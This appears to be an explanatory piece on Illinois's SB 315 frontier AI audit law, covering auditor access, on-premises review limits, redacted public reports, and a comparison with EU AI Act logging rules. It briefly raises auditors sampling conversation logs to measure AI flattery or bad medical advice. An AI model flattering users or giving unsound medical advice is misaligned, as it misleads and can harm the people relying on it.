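Illinois is the first US state to require independent audits of frontier AI developers. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reports that the governor signed the law, SB 315, on July 6, 2026, and that it takes effect on January 1, 2027. The annual audits begin a year later and apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. California and New York don't require independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

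The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* entitles auditors to "all materials reasonably necessary" for their work, but its provisions on AI developers don't mention logs, transcripts or sampling. Developers must publish a framework that covers how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents, and auditors check whether they follow it, so an auditor might argue that logs are necessary. But the framework concerns catastrophic risks, such as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. An auditor who wanted transcripts to measure flattery or bad medical advice would have a much weaker case.

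The Act also allows developers to make auditors work on the company's premises and to restrict note-taking and copying. These rules could make it easier to let auditors read private conversations, but limits on notes might make it harder to record and check a sample of 1,000. The developer chooses and pays the auditor but can't make payment depend on the findings.

The auditor's report must describe the audit's methods and the information reviewed. Developers must publish a redacted version within 30 days, so the public may learn whether an auditor sampled the logs and who drew the sample. DLA Piper (2026) points out that no state body has an explicit right to see the unredacted report.

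Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to allow automatic recording of events. The requirement takes effect in December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. However, as Zhao notes, it doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim about a system.
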